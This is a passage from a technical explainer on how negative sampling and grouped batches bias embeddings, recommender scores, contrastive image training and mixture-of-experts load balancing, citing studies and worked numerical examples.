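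LexVec's word vectors had no preferred direction when it was trained without negative samples. With 5 negative samples they tended to point the same way, and with 20 they did so more strongly, with the context vectors pointing the opposite way. LexVec has no log k shift, so the shift isn't necessary for a cone. GloVe's biases aren't necessary to prevent one, because LexVec also avoids a cone without biases when it has no negative samples. Like GloVe, LexVec without negative samples ignores pairs of words that never occur together.

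A broader version of the constant explanation fits these results. In the Wikipedia table, 99.07% of possible pairs never occurred. These pairs made up 51% of the negatives that LexVec drew, and all had a target of −2. Adding negatives gives these pairs more weight, so the vectors have to reproduce a negative constant more closely. Salle and Villavicencio also factorised the table with its negative values set to zero. The word vectors still leaned towards their average, but the context vectors were roughly at right angles to it instead of opposite. The mirror image thus seems to require negative targets, and SGNS has many of them.

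### Would the full softmax produce a cone too?

Mimno and Thompson conclude that the cone comes from negative sampling, not from the general aim of learning embeddings. Varying the number of negative samples shows that they control the strength of the effect. The comparison with GloVe is weaker evidence, because GloVe differs from SGNS in its loss, its bias terms and its treatment of unobserved pairs. An exact comparison would use skip-gram trained with the full softmax and otherwise identical settings.

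Language models are only partly comparable because they ordinarily train with a full softmax over tokens. Still, Gao and colleagues found in 2019 that these models' token embeddings cluster in a small region away from the origin. A later explanation, the "common enemy effect", is that at each training step, the softmax gradient moves the correct token's embedding towards the model's internal vector for the current position and moves all other tokens' embeddings away from it. Tokens that are rarely correct are therefore pushed mostly in shared directions.

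*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this account is incomplete. The pushes are proportional to the predicted probabilities, and together they equal the pull. In the three-word softmax example at the beginning, the correct word moves by 0.33 and the other two by −0.24 and −0.09, which add to zero. The average output embedding therefore cannot move under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same step size.

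Most language models use another optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. This enlarges the updates for rare tokens relative to common ones, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average embedding drifts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this on models with 125 million parameters. They compared ordinary Adam, SGD for the embeddings only, and Coupled Adam, their variant that uses the same divisor for all token embeddings. Their isotropy score is close to 1 when the embeddings spread evenly and close to 0 when they crowd together.

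| Training tokens | Isotropy: Adam | Isotropy: Coupled Adam | Isotropy: SGD | Loss: Adam | Loss: Coupled Adam | Loss: SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 3.07 | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| 20 billion | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

The softmax was the same in every run, so in these models most of the crowding came from the optimiser. This weakens the objection that full-softmax models crowd anyway. SGNS ordinarily uses plain gradient steps, and its updates still don't cancel. With five negatives, the weights at the start of training add up to −2, as calculated above. The SGNS loss can therefore shift the average context vector by itself, which the full softmax with SGD cannot do.

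That argument does not apply to the word vectors, but the softmax can push them toward a shared direction for a separate reason. Its scores must reflect how common each context is. In the previous section's example, "the" was 30 times as common as context A, so for a word with no special link to either, the score of "the" must exceed that of A by log 30, or about 3.4. This difference is the same for all such words. Without bias terms, a model can produce it by giving all the word vectors a shared component and spreading the context vectors along that direction, from common to rare.

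If this reasoning is right, skip-gram with a full softmax would also crowd its word vectors to some extent, but some of its context vectors would point the same way as the word vectors and others the opposite way. Having all the context vectors point opposite to the word vectors would then be more distinctive of negative sampling than the crowding itself. Confirming this would require the missing control run with a full softmax.

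### What crowding does to cosine similarity

People usually find similar words by comparing cosines. A shared component raises the cosine of every pair, including unrelated ones. Suppose each word vector consists of a shared part with a squared length of 1.61, as in the five-negative example, and an individual part of length 1. If r is the cosine between the individual parts of two words, the cosine between the full vectors is

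(1.61 + r) / 2.61.

Two words whose individual parts are at right angles then have a cosine of 0.62. If r is 0.5, the cosine is 0.81. An analyst who treated a cosine of 0.6 as a sign of similarity would conclude that nearly all words are similar.

However, the formula always rises with r, so the order of the pairs doesn't change and a word's nearest neighbours stay the same. Mimno and Thompson left open why the cone does so little harm on standard tests. The unchanged order may be part of the answer, since those tests compare rankings. When they subtracted the average vector from all the words, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN.

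Stronger crowding can accompany better vectors. When Salle and Villavicencio raised the number of negatives in LexVec from 0 to 20, correlation on a rare-word test rose from 0.426 to 0.441, although on SimLex it fell from 0.353 to 0.323. The nearest neighbours of "monocultures" included "shebang" and "voluntas" without negatives, and "monoculture", "crops" and "agroforestry" with 20. The cone may not have caused the improvement, because additional negatives also give the model more information about which words do not occur together.

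Rankings do change if the shared component differs between words. If one word has the shared part above, another has a shared part with a squared length of only 0.4, and their individual parts are at right angles, their cosine is 0.42, compared with 0.62 for two unrelated words of the first kind. Two frequent words could then look more alike than a frequent and a rare word for reasons unrelated to meaning.

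### The shuffled-corpus test

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that pairs of frequent words had the highest cosines in vectors trained on English Wikipedia. They grouped words by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. The pattern appeared in SGNS, in GloVe and in FastText, a relative of SGNS that also uses parts of words. This alone did not establish a distortion, since frequent words might really be closer in meaning.

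To remove meaning from the comparison, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained again. Each word kept its frequency but lost its real neighbours, so the average cosine similarity should have been the same for every combination of groups. It still depended strongly on frequency, and four more shuffles gave the same qualitative result. In the SGNS vectors, the two directions with the most variation both followed word frequency.

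The constant may explain the SGNS result. In shuffled text every true PMI is zero, so the vectors have almost nothing to represent except the constant. Frequent words receive many updates and can settle near the common direction, while rare words have few, noisy co-occurrences, which scatter their vectors. Valentini and colleagues also found the rare words more spread out and suggest that noise is the reason.

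But negative sampling is not the general cause of the frequency effect, because GloVe, which draws no negatives, also has the effect in a different form. Valentini and colleagues also found it in all 36 combinations of SGNS settings they tried, which included 1, 5 and 15 negatives and two noise distributions. No setting made the effect consistently stronger or weaker when they measured similarity by cosine. The number of negatives thus controls how strong the cone is but has no comparable influence on how cosine similarity varies with frequency.

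The distortion matters most to social scientists who use cosines to measure stereotypes in a body of text. A common score for gender bias is a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he", reducing the word's count from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000, while the count of "she" hardly changed. The bias scores shifted even though the remaining sentences with "he" were a random sample. With SGNS, the shift affected mainly frequent words. With GloVe, it was larger, and when "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess".

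The direction of the frequency effect also depends on the kind of embedding. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines *understate* the similarity of frequent words in BERT, a language model that produces a new vector for each occurrence of a word. When people judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, they said it did for 54% of the pairs with the most frequent words, while a cosine threshold gave 25%. A frequent word's vectors were more widely scattered than a rare word's, which tends to lower their cosines. A correction for SGNS vectors could therefore increase the error in BERT.

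### Does anisotropy matter in current language models?

Crowding is still common, but its degree varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent language models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic one. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) list the training objective, the gradients of rare tokens and the attention mechanism among the proposed explanations, and add their own, based on the geometry of syntax. They also point out that crowding may be useful, because it concentrates information in fewer dimensions, and successful fine-tuning often needs only a few.

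Reducing the crowding has had modest effects on prediction. In the largest runs by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the isotropy score from 0.34 to 0.65 but lowered the loss only from 2.131 to 2.129. With a quarter of the data, the loss was slightly worse than with ordinary Adam. They trained each of these large models only once, so differences in loss this small could be noise. The embeddings improved more clearly as measures of word similarity, with their correlation with human ratings rising from 0.54 to 0.67 in the longer run.

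For text embedding models, the best degree of crowding seems to depend on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites several studies in which spreading embeddings more evenly improved judgements of sentence similarity, and another in which it did not necessarily improve clustering. Its own results suggest that recent models spread their embeddings more evenly for some tasks than for others.

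Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested the link to performance most systematically. They trained 108 small language models with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings, and measured the effective rank of each model's output embeddings, roughly the number of directions the embeddings substantially use. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two. Batch size and weight decay (which continually shrinks the weights) strongly affected the rank and could affect performance separately. Average cosine similarity closely followed effective rank and added little information.

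None of the geometric measures reliably predicted performance on later tasks. Extreme crowding did cause a problem in the smallest models, which had 4 million parameters besides the embeddings. Some of these models performed well despite a very low effective rank, but deteriorated severely when Kulkarni and colleagues stored their weights with fewer bits.

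## How do sampled negatives bias recommenders and search systems?

Language models keep their vocabularies manageable by splitting rare words into pieces, but recommenders have no equally simple way to shrink a catalogue of films or songs. *gSASRec* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2023) calculates that with a catalogue of a million items, one training batch of 64 user histories, each 200 items long, needs 51 gigabytes for the scores alone. Recommenders therefore still train on samples of negatives, as do search systems that match queries to passages.

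Many recommenders and search systems have the same form as skip-gram. One network turns the user or query into a vector, another turns each item or passage into a vector, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors.

### Popular items as wrong answers

Sampled softmax applies the softmax to the correct item and n sampled negatives instead of the whole catalogue. For a user u, a chosen item p and negatives d₁ to dₙ, the loss is

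−log( exp(s(u, p)) / (exp(s(u, p)) + Σ exp(s(u, dᵢ))) ).

In-batch negatives are items that other users in the same training batch chose, used as wrong answers for this user. They require the least computation of any negatives because the network already has to compute a vector for each item in the batch. In a batch of 1,000 user-item pairs, an item that accounts for 1% of all interactions appears about ten times, while one that accounts for 0.1% appears about once. The more popular item is therefore used as a wrong answer about ten times as often, and training pushes its score down too far.

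As with word embeddings, the best score is log P(d|u) − log Q(d) plus a constant for each user, where Q(d) is the probability of drawing item d as a negative. With in-batch negatives, Q(d) is the item's popularity, so the model learns PMI. Suppose a user is equally likely to play either of two songs next, but one is ten times as popular overall. The model scores the popular song lower by log 10, or 2.30. It would score the songs equally only if this user were ten times as likely to play the popular one. Subtracting frequency helped with word similarity, but it is a mistake when the system is meant to predict the user's next choice.

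### Subtracting the log of the sampling probability

The usual repair starts from the softmax denominator, Z = Σ exp(s(d)), which sums over the whole catalogue. Draw an item with probability Q(d) and divide exp(s(d)) by Q(d). The average over many draws is

Σ Q(d) · exp(s(d)) / Q(d) = Σ exp(s(d)) = Z.

Dividing exp(s(d)) by Q(d) is the same as subtracting log Q(d) from the score, so practitioners call this the logQ correction. The table applies it to two items that both have a score of 2, with 1,000 negatives.

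| Item | Sampling probability | Expected draws | Total without correction | Corrected score | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.01 | 10 | 73.9 | 6.61 | 7,389 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 1 | 7.4 | 8.91 | 7,389 |

Without the correction, the popular item contributes ten times as much to the denominator. The correction makes the contributions equal, as they are in the full softmax. It applies only during training, so the finished system ranks items by the plain score, which now estimates log P(d|u) up to a constant.

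*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the standard version. It also divides the correct item's term by its sampling probability, as if that item had been sampled by chance, but the correct item is always present. Suppose the model gives the correct item a probability of 0.1, and training uses 100 other items as negatives. On a scale where Z is 1, the negatives' terms add up to about 90. If the correct item's sampling probability is 0.001, its term is 0.1/0.001, or 100, so its estimated probability is 100/190, or 0.53. The update is proportional to one minus this probability, so it is about half as large as it should be. At a sampling probability of 0.01, the term is 10 and the estimate is correct. With few negatives, the flaw therefore weakens the updates that raise rare items' scores.

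The repaired loss leaves the correct item out of the denominator and multiplies the whole loss by one minus the item's estimated probability. Khrylchenko and colleagues report consistent improvements on two public datasets and on a music streaming service with more than 300 billion interactions. Their public tests with mixed negatives still have a smaller mismatch, because half the negatives are drawn uniformly from the catalogue but the correction uses popularity alone. Rare items therefore appear as negatives more often than the correction assumes, and the loss counts them too heavily as wrong answers.

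Ma and Collins's consistency proof for the ranking variant covers the standard correction, and it holds despite the flaw. The standard updates differ from those of the full softmax during training, but they average to zero at the right answer. The flaw should matter most for models too small to fit every user and for training that stops early.

Omitting the correction can also be deliberate. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (Cheng, 2026) describes a method that draws negatives by current popularity, learns PMI, and adds popularity back when it makes recommendations. Cheng sees the error as changing the target without stating or recovering it.

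### What more negatives can fix

Even with the correction, some bias remains. The estimate of Z is right on average, but the loss contains log Z, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. For example, estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, whose logarithm is zero, but their own logarithms average −0.14. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, derive the approximate size of this bias for k negatives as

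−χ²/(2k), where χ² = Σ P(d)²/Q(d) − 1.

Here P is the model's own softmax distribution, and χ² measures how far the sampling distribution departs from P. If the catalogue had only two equally probable items and the sampler drew one ten times as often as the other, χ² would be 2.03. The bias would be −0.20 with 5 negatives and −0.01 with 100. Using more negatives per step would reduce the bias, but training for more steps would not. The variance, χ²/k, falls at the same rate as the bias when negatives are added.

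Pu and colleagues find that using more negatives in noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) reduces the variance, but a gap between the NCE loss and the softmax loss remains however many are used. They tested both methods with matrix factorisation, which learns one vector per user and one per item, and with SASRec, a transformer that reads a user's history in order. The table gives NDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant items near the top of a list of 20. The MovieLens dataset contains film ratings, and Gowalla contains visits to places.

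| Model and data | Sampled softmax, k = 5 | Sampled softmax, k = 100 | NCE, k = 5 | NCE, k = 100 | Full softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.266 |
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.095 |
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.018 | 0.152 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| SASRec, Gowalla | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.047 |

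The matrix factorisation results fit the theory, since only sampled softmax gains much from extra negatives. The SASRec results fit it less well. On MovieLens, NCE improved nearly eightfold between 5 and 100 negatives, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the number of negatives has a negligible effect on NCE.

The theory also supports a weaker claim than "irreducible bias" suggests. The gap is in the value of the loss, and two losses can differ in value but have the same optimum. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that NCE has the same optimum as the softmax and that its gradient approaches the softmax gradient as k grows, as Dyer had shown. The permanent gap therefore does not show that a model trained with NCE learns something different, and the flat results for matrix factorisation need another explanation.

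The choice of negatives mattered as well as their number. When Pu and colleagues drew 500 candidates and kept the 100 with the highest scores, matrix factorisation on MovieLens rose from 0.264 to 0.274 with sampled softmax and from 0.242 to 0.277 with NCE. They attribute the gain to more closely matching the softmax distribution. But both results exceed the full softmax's 0.266, and a better approximation alone would not be expected to outperform the full softmax. Concentrating on high-scoring negatives probably also changes the objective to favour the top of the list. With SASRec, both methods improved but stayed below the full softmax.

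### Sampling by cluster

The ideal sampling distribution is the model's own softmax, because χ² is then zero, but drawing from it exactly requires scoring every item. Two-level sampling approximates it with less computation. It groups similar items into clusters in advance, picks a cluster by the score of its average vector, and then applies a softmax to only the items in that cluster.

*Two-Level Softmax Sampling Done Right* (Bendada and Salha-Galvan, 2026) shows that this procedure picks clusters with the wrong probabilities because it ignores their size and the spread of their scores. If clusters of 100 and 1,000 items have the same average score, the procedure picks them equally often, so an item in the small cluster comes up about ten times as often as an equally good item in the large one. To see the effect of spread, take two equally large clusters, one where every item scores 0 and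 one where half the items score 1 and half score −1. Their average scores are equal, but the exponentials of the scores average 1 in the first cluster and 1.54 in the second, so the exact softmax would choose the second 1.54 times as often. For bell-shaped scores with variance σ², an item is oversampled in proportion to 1/(cluster size × exp(σ²/2)).

The remedy is to multiply each cluster's weight by its size or, for a fuller correction, by both its size and exp(σ²/2). Bendada and Salha-Galvan tested both versions on 19.6 million video embeddings in 1,024 clusters. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure the mismatch with the exact softmax. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so lower values concentrate the probability on fewer items. At a temperature of 0.1, the size correction reduced the mismatch from 0.0297 to 0.0051,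 and the full correction reduced it to 0.0002. At 0.05, the size correction slightly increased the mismatch, from 0.0541 to 0.0551, while the full correction reduced it to 0.0129. On artificial data with balanced clusters, the full correction did worse than no correction at 0.05. These exceptions weaken the recommendation to always use the size correction, although it takes no extra time.

These experiments compare sampling distributions, not trained models. If the samples serve as training negatives, the trainer can multiply the probabilities of the two steps to get each item's actual sampling probability, then subtract the logarithm of that probability as before. The distortion then raises χ², so training needs more negatives, but the distortion need not shift the target.

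### False negatives

Sampling can also select false negatives, which are relevant items that training treats as irrelevant. Search datasets contain many potential false negatives because nobody has labelled every relevant passage for every query.

Hard negatives, which resemble correct answers, increase the risk but can also improve search results. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports the gains on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. Results are scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, with zero if none is in the top ten. Training with random in-batch negatives gave a score of 0.261. Adding negatives that share keywords with the query raised it to 0.299. ANCE, a method that repeatedly searches the collection with the partly trained model and uses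 the top-ranked unlabelled passages as negatives, reached 0.330.

The same search also finds relevant passages that lack a label. Suppose a collection of a million passages contains ten that answer a query, and only one has a label. A negative drawn at random has about a nine in a million chance of being relevant. If a good model ranks the other nine among its top 20 unlabelled passages, 45% of the negatives drawn from that list are relevant. This share rises as the model improves. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from the developers of RocketQA, another retrieval system, that 70% of top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant.

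RocketQA filters the mined passages with a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the query and the passage together. Other systems use a language model for this or discard passages above a similarity threshold. A different approach softens the penalty, for example by label smoothing, which assigns the negatives a small share of the target probability. Wischounig and colleagues report these gains from reducing false negatives:

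| Dataset | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.330 | 0.370 | 12.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.654 | 0.735 | 12.4% |
| Natural Questions | 81.9 | 84.1 | 2.7% |

The MS MARCO row compares ANCE with RocketQA, so filtering may not account for the whole gain.

False negatives come from missing labels, so switching to the full softmax would not eliminate them. The full softmax treats every unlabelled passage as wrong and lowers its score in proportion to its predicted probability, so it 
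lowers relevant passages the most when the model ranks them highly. Random sampling rarely selects these unlabelled relevant passages, while mining selects them often.

### Overconfidence and a reversed ranking

Uniform sampling avoids the popularity penalty because Q(d) is the same for every item, but it can make a model overconfident. SASRec was originally trained with one uniform negative per observed item to classify each item separately as real or random, much as SGNS is. If an item in a catalogue of 10,000 has a 1% chance of being next, the best classifier gives it a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001), or 0.990. An item with a 5% chance gets 0.998. The order is right, but both items look almost certain. Petrov and Macdonald argue that such a model learns mainly to separate good items from bad ones and gives too little weight to small differences among the best. With 256 negatives,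 the two probabilities would be 0.28 and 0.66.

This difference in training confounded a comparison between architectures. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) recounts that BERT4Rec, a later transformer that reads the history in both directions, beat SASRec on four datasets and six measures in BERT4Rec's original publication. BERT4Rec's developers credited reading in both directions, but BERT4Rec also used the full softmax, while SASRec used a single negative. Petrov and Macdonald found that the models performed similarly once they controlled for negative sampling. In *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (2023), Klenitskiy and Vasilev trained both models with BERT4Rec's loss, and SASRec was significantly more accurate and faster to train. SASRec also won with sampled negatives, provided there were many more than one. The studies differ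 on whether the architectures perform equally well, but both attribute SASRec's original deficit to how it was trained.

Petrov and Macdonald built gSASRec, which uses more negatives and a loss designed to counter overconfidence. On MovieLens, its NDCG@10 was 9.47% higher than BERT4Rec's, and it took 73% less time to train. On Steam, a video game dataset, its NDCG@10 was 1.46% lower, but the difference was not significant. On Gowalla, where the catalogue was too large for BERT4Rec, gSASRec beat the original SASRec by 47%. The new loss also raised BERT4Rec's score on MovieLens by 7.2% when BERT4Rec was trained with four negatives, so the benefit is not specific to SASRec.

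Later work supports only part of this account. Khrylchenko and colleagues could not reproduce the Gowalla results with the public code and left that dataset out of their comparison. The 2026 SASRec runs in the table above confirm that too few negatives can greatly reduce accuracy, but they do not measure confidence. Extra negatives also reduce noise and provide more information, so overconfidence may explain only part of the loss in accuracy.

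### Do negative updates have a lasting effect of their own?

Cheng argues that negative updates have no separate lasting effect under the full softmax, though explanations of popularity bias and crowded embeddings often treat them as a force that keeps pushing items away. Each step moves an item's vector along the user's vector, by an amount proportional to 1 − q if the user chose the item and to −q otherwise, where q is the model's probability for the item. At the optimum, the positive and negative updates balance exactly. For example, if the true probability is 0.05 and the model has learned it correctly, the item moves up by 0.95 in 5% of cases and down by 0.05 in the other 95%, so its average movement is 0.0475 − 0.0475 = 0.

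The balance holds only on average and only at the optimum. The count of an item expected to appear four times is typically off by about 50%, compared with 1% for an item expected to appear 10,000 times. Rare items can therefore drift together during a real training run, and Cheng accepts that limited training and sampling can both matter. Even under this argument, uncorrected in-batch sampling causes a lasting bias, because its updates balance at log P(d|u) − log Q(d) instead of log P(d|u).

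Cheng also shows that popularity can shape scores without any sampling, through the mechanism the previous section proposed for word vectors under a full softmax. In a test on 459,105 shopping events with 20,000 items, a model trained with an exact softmax learned a popularity pattern shared across users, which accounted for 1.9% of the squared variation in scores. Supplying log popularity as a separate term reduced that share by 98.6%. Even without that term, the item vectors had little direction in common, with an average cosine of 0.027.

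The separate term worsened log-likelihood on held-out events by 0.55%. Adding recent popularity back when ranking recommendations raised NDCG@50 from 0.187 to 0.214, but reduced the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user from 98% to 73%. The test used three random starts and a simple model with one vector for each of 1,413 users, so the size of these effects may differ in larger systems.

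## What happens when examples grouped for the hardware influence one another?

With in-batch negatives, the other users in a batch affect what a recommender learns about each user. Even without negatives, examples can affect one another because hardware processes them in groups. A large batch rarely fits on one device, so engineers split it into micro-batches. They also join short texts into long sequences to keep the processors busy. If a calculation uses the whole group, the result for one example depends on which others shared its device or sequence.

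### How batch normalisation gives away the answer

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. A program makes two altered versions, or views, of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a vector and has to match it with the other view of the same picture among many views of other pictures, called negatives. The loss is a softmax over the vectors' dot products. This training is meant to produce features that help with other tasks, such as classifying or locating objects.

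Two influential methods differ mainly in where they get their negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which keeps a queue of up to 65,536 vectors from recent batches so it can reuse them without encoding the pictures again. A second network encodes the views that enter the queue. After each step, each of its weights becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the matching weight of the main network, so it changes slowly and the vectors in the queue stay comparable. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which uses the other views in the current batch instead of a queue. With 8,192 pictures in a batch, each view has 16,382 negatives.

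Both methods use a standard image network that contains batch normalisation. For each internal feature, this operation subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

y = (x − μ) / σ.

Each device commonly computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from only its own pictures. MoCo's main training runs split 256 pictures across 8 GPUs, or 32 per GPU.

The normalised values carry information about the group. A value of 5 becomes 1 in a group with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, but −0.5 in a group with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation. An internal value that would otherwise be identical for every picture can therefore serve as a label for the group. Normally, one device receives both views of its 32 pictures, so the first and second views have very similar statistics, and the two views that the network has to match get similar labels.

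In MoCo, this label is enough to identify the right answer, which is the only candidate from the current group because all the negatives come from earlier batches. A network that guesses at random among 65,537 candidates has a loss of log 65,537, or about 11.1. By reading the label, it could reduce the loss almost to zero without recognising anything in the pictures. In SimCLR, the label only narrows the choice, because some negatives are on the same device and share the label. With 4,096 pictures on 128 processor cores, it would cut the candidates from 8,191 to 63, and random guessing would then give a loss of 4.1 instead of 9.0.

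He and colleagues trained MoCo with and without a repair for this leak. Without the repair, accuracy on the matching exercise quickly rose above 99.9%, but the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features soon dropped. They plotted these results only for the first 80 passes through the data and gave no final scores, so the damage to a fully trained model is uncertain. A variant that takes its negatives from the current batch had the same problem, but one that compares each picture with a vector stored during an earlier pass avoided it because the two vectors came from different groups.

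The repair shuffles the pictures before distributing the second views among the GPUs, and restores their order afterwards. Each GPU still averages over 32 pictures, so the statistics are as noisy as before, but the two views of a picture are now grouped with different pictures. This makes the repair a good test of the cause, because the improvement must come from separating the two views. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote only that leaked information was "possibly" the reason.

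SimCLR instead computes the batch normalisation mean and variance over all devices. Every view then gets the same normalisation, so the normalisation doesn't reveal which device processed it. This is equivalent to batch normalisation over the full batch, but it requires the communication between devices that local statistics were meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues also mention layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from one example at a time and so cannot leak information about a group.

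Chen and colleagues found another unwanted cue, unrelated to hardware. Two crops of the same picture usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone. When they raised the strength of the random colour changes applied to the crops from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the features rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The colour cue is an example of shortcut learning and, unlike the batch-normalisation cue, would remain if the whole batch fitted on one device.

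### Why local load balancing penalises specialised experts

In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have many weights but use only some of them for any one token. The router stores one vector per expert and scores each expert by the dot product of that vector with the token's internal vector, or hidden state. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the experts with the highest probabilities process the token.

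Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router choose it more often. Popular experts also slow down the hardware, because the devices that hold the other experts have to wait. Most developers therefore add a load-balancing loss,

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert.

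The result depends on which tokens are used to compute f and P. Suppose there are two experts and two micro-batches of equal size, one all code and the other all prose. A specialised router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2, each with probability 1.

| Tokens in the calculation | f₁, f₂ | P₁, P₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code micro-batch | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 |
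| Prose micro-batch | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 × (0 + 1) = 2 |
| Whole batch | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 |

When f equals P, as it does here, the lowest possible loss is 1. The specialised router achieves this over the whole batch because it is perfectly balanced. But when the loss is calculated on each device and then averaged, it is 2, the worst possible value for two experts. A router that ignores the content and splits every micro-batch evenly scores 1 under both calculations.

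The averages of fᵢ and Pᵢ over the micro-batches are the same in both calculations. The difference arises because the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

L (local) = L (whole batch) + N Σ cov(fᵢ, Pᵢ).

In the example, each covariance is 0.25, so the extra term is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 1. The term grows whenever an expert is used more on some micro-batches than on others. The local calculation is biased, not just noisy, because adding more micro-batches of the same kind does not remove the term.

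The loss affects training through P, because f is a count and has no gradient. Suppose the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.9 for code and sends all the code there. With local counts, the loss on the code micro-batch is 2 × (1 × 0.9) = 1.8, and the router can lower it by moving probability to the other expert. With whole-batch counts of 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 2 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 1. This loss stays at 1 however the router divides its probability, so it does not push code away from expert 1.

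Qiu, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* (January 2025) that most open-source training software used local counts. In large language model training, a micro-batch often contains only a few sequences, and data pipelines often fill it with text from one domain. Such a micro-batch is close to the two-expert example.

This repair requires the devices to exchange only one number per expert, because if each device uses the whole-batch shares f but its own P, the average of their losses exactly equals the whole-batch loss. When there are too few devices to process the batch at once, a buffer can add up the counts from successive micro-batches.

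### What the local calculation did to quality

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with local and wider counts. The smallest has 3.4 billion parameters and uses 0.6 billion of them for each token. The table gives average perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) and the percentage of correct answers on two tests: MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

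| Parameters, training tokens | Sequences used for f | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
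| 43 billion, 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Counting over more sequences lowered perplexity by 1.4% to 3.0%. Benchmark scores were less consistent, and the smallest model scored higher on GSM8K with 128 sequences (28.8) than with 512. Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs from other starting values, but perplexity improved in every comparison. In the smallest model, using six experts per token instead of four, which takes 50% more expert computation, helped less than counting over eight sequences instead of two.

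Qiu and colleagues tested whether a wider count helps only because it includes more tokens and so estimates the shares more precisely. They calculated f from tokens drawn at random from the whole batch, using only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with whole-batch counts and well below the 8.167 with local ones. The longer runs showed the same pattern, with 7.214 for the random sample, 7.198 for the whole batch and 7.383 for local counts. The harm from local counts therefore came almost entirely from the similarity of the tokens in a micro-batch rather than their small number.

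A rough calculation supports this. A micro-batch of four sequences has 16,384 tokens. If each token goes to four of 64 experts, each expert should receive about 1,024 tokens. With randomly sampled tokens, that count would vary by only about 3%, so adding more tokens could not improve the estimate much.

Weakening the local loss, in case it was too strong, does not make it a substitute for the whole-batch loss. When Qiu and colleagues reduced its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and then to 0.001, perplexity changed only from 8.167 to 8.154 and then to 8.159.

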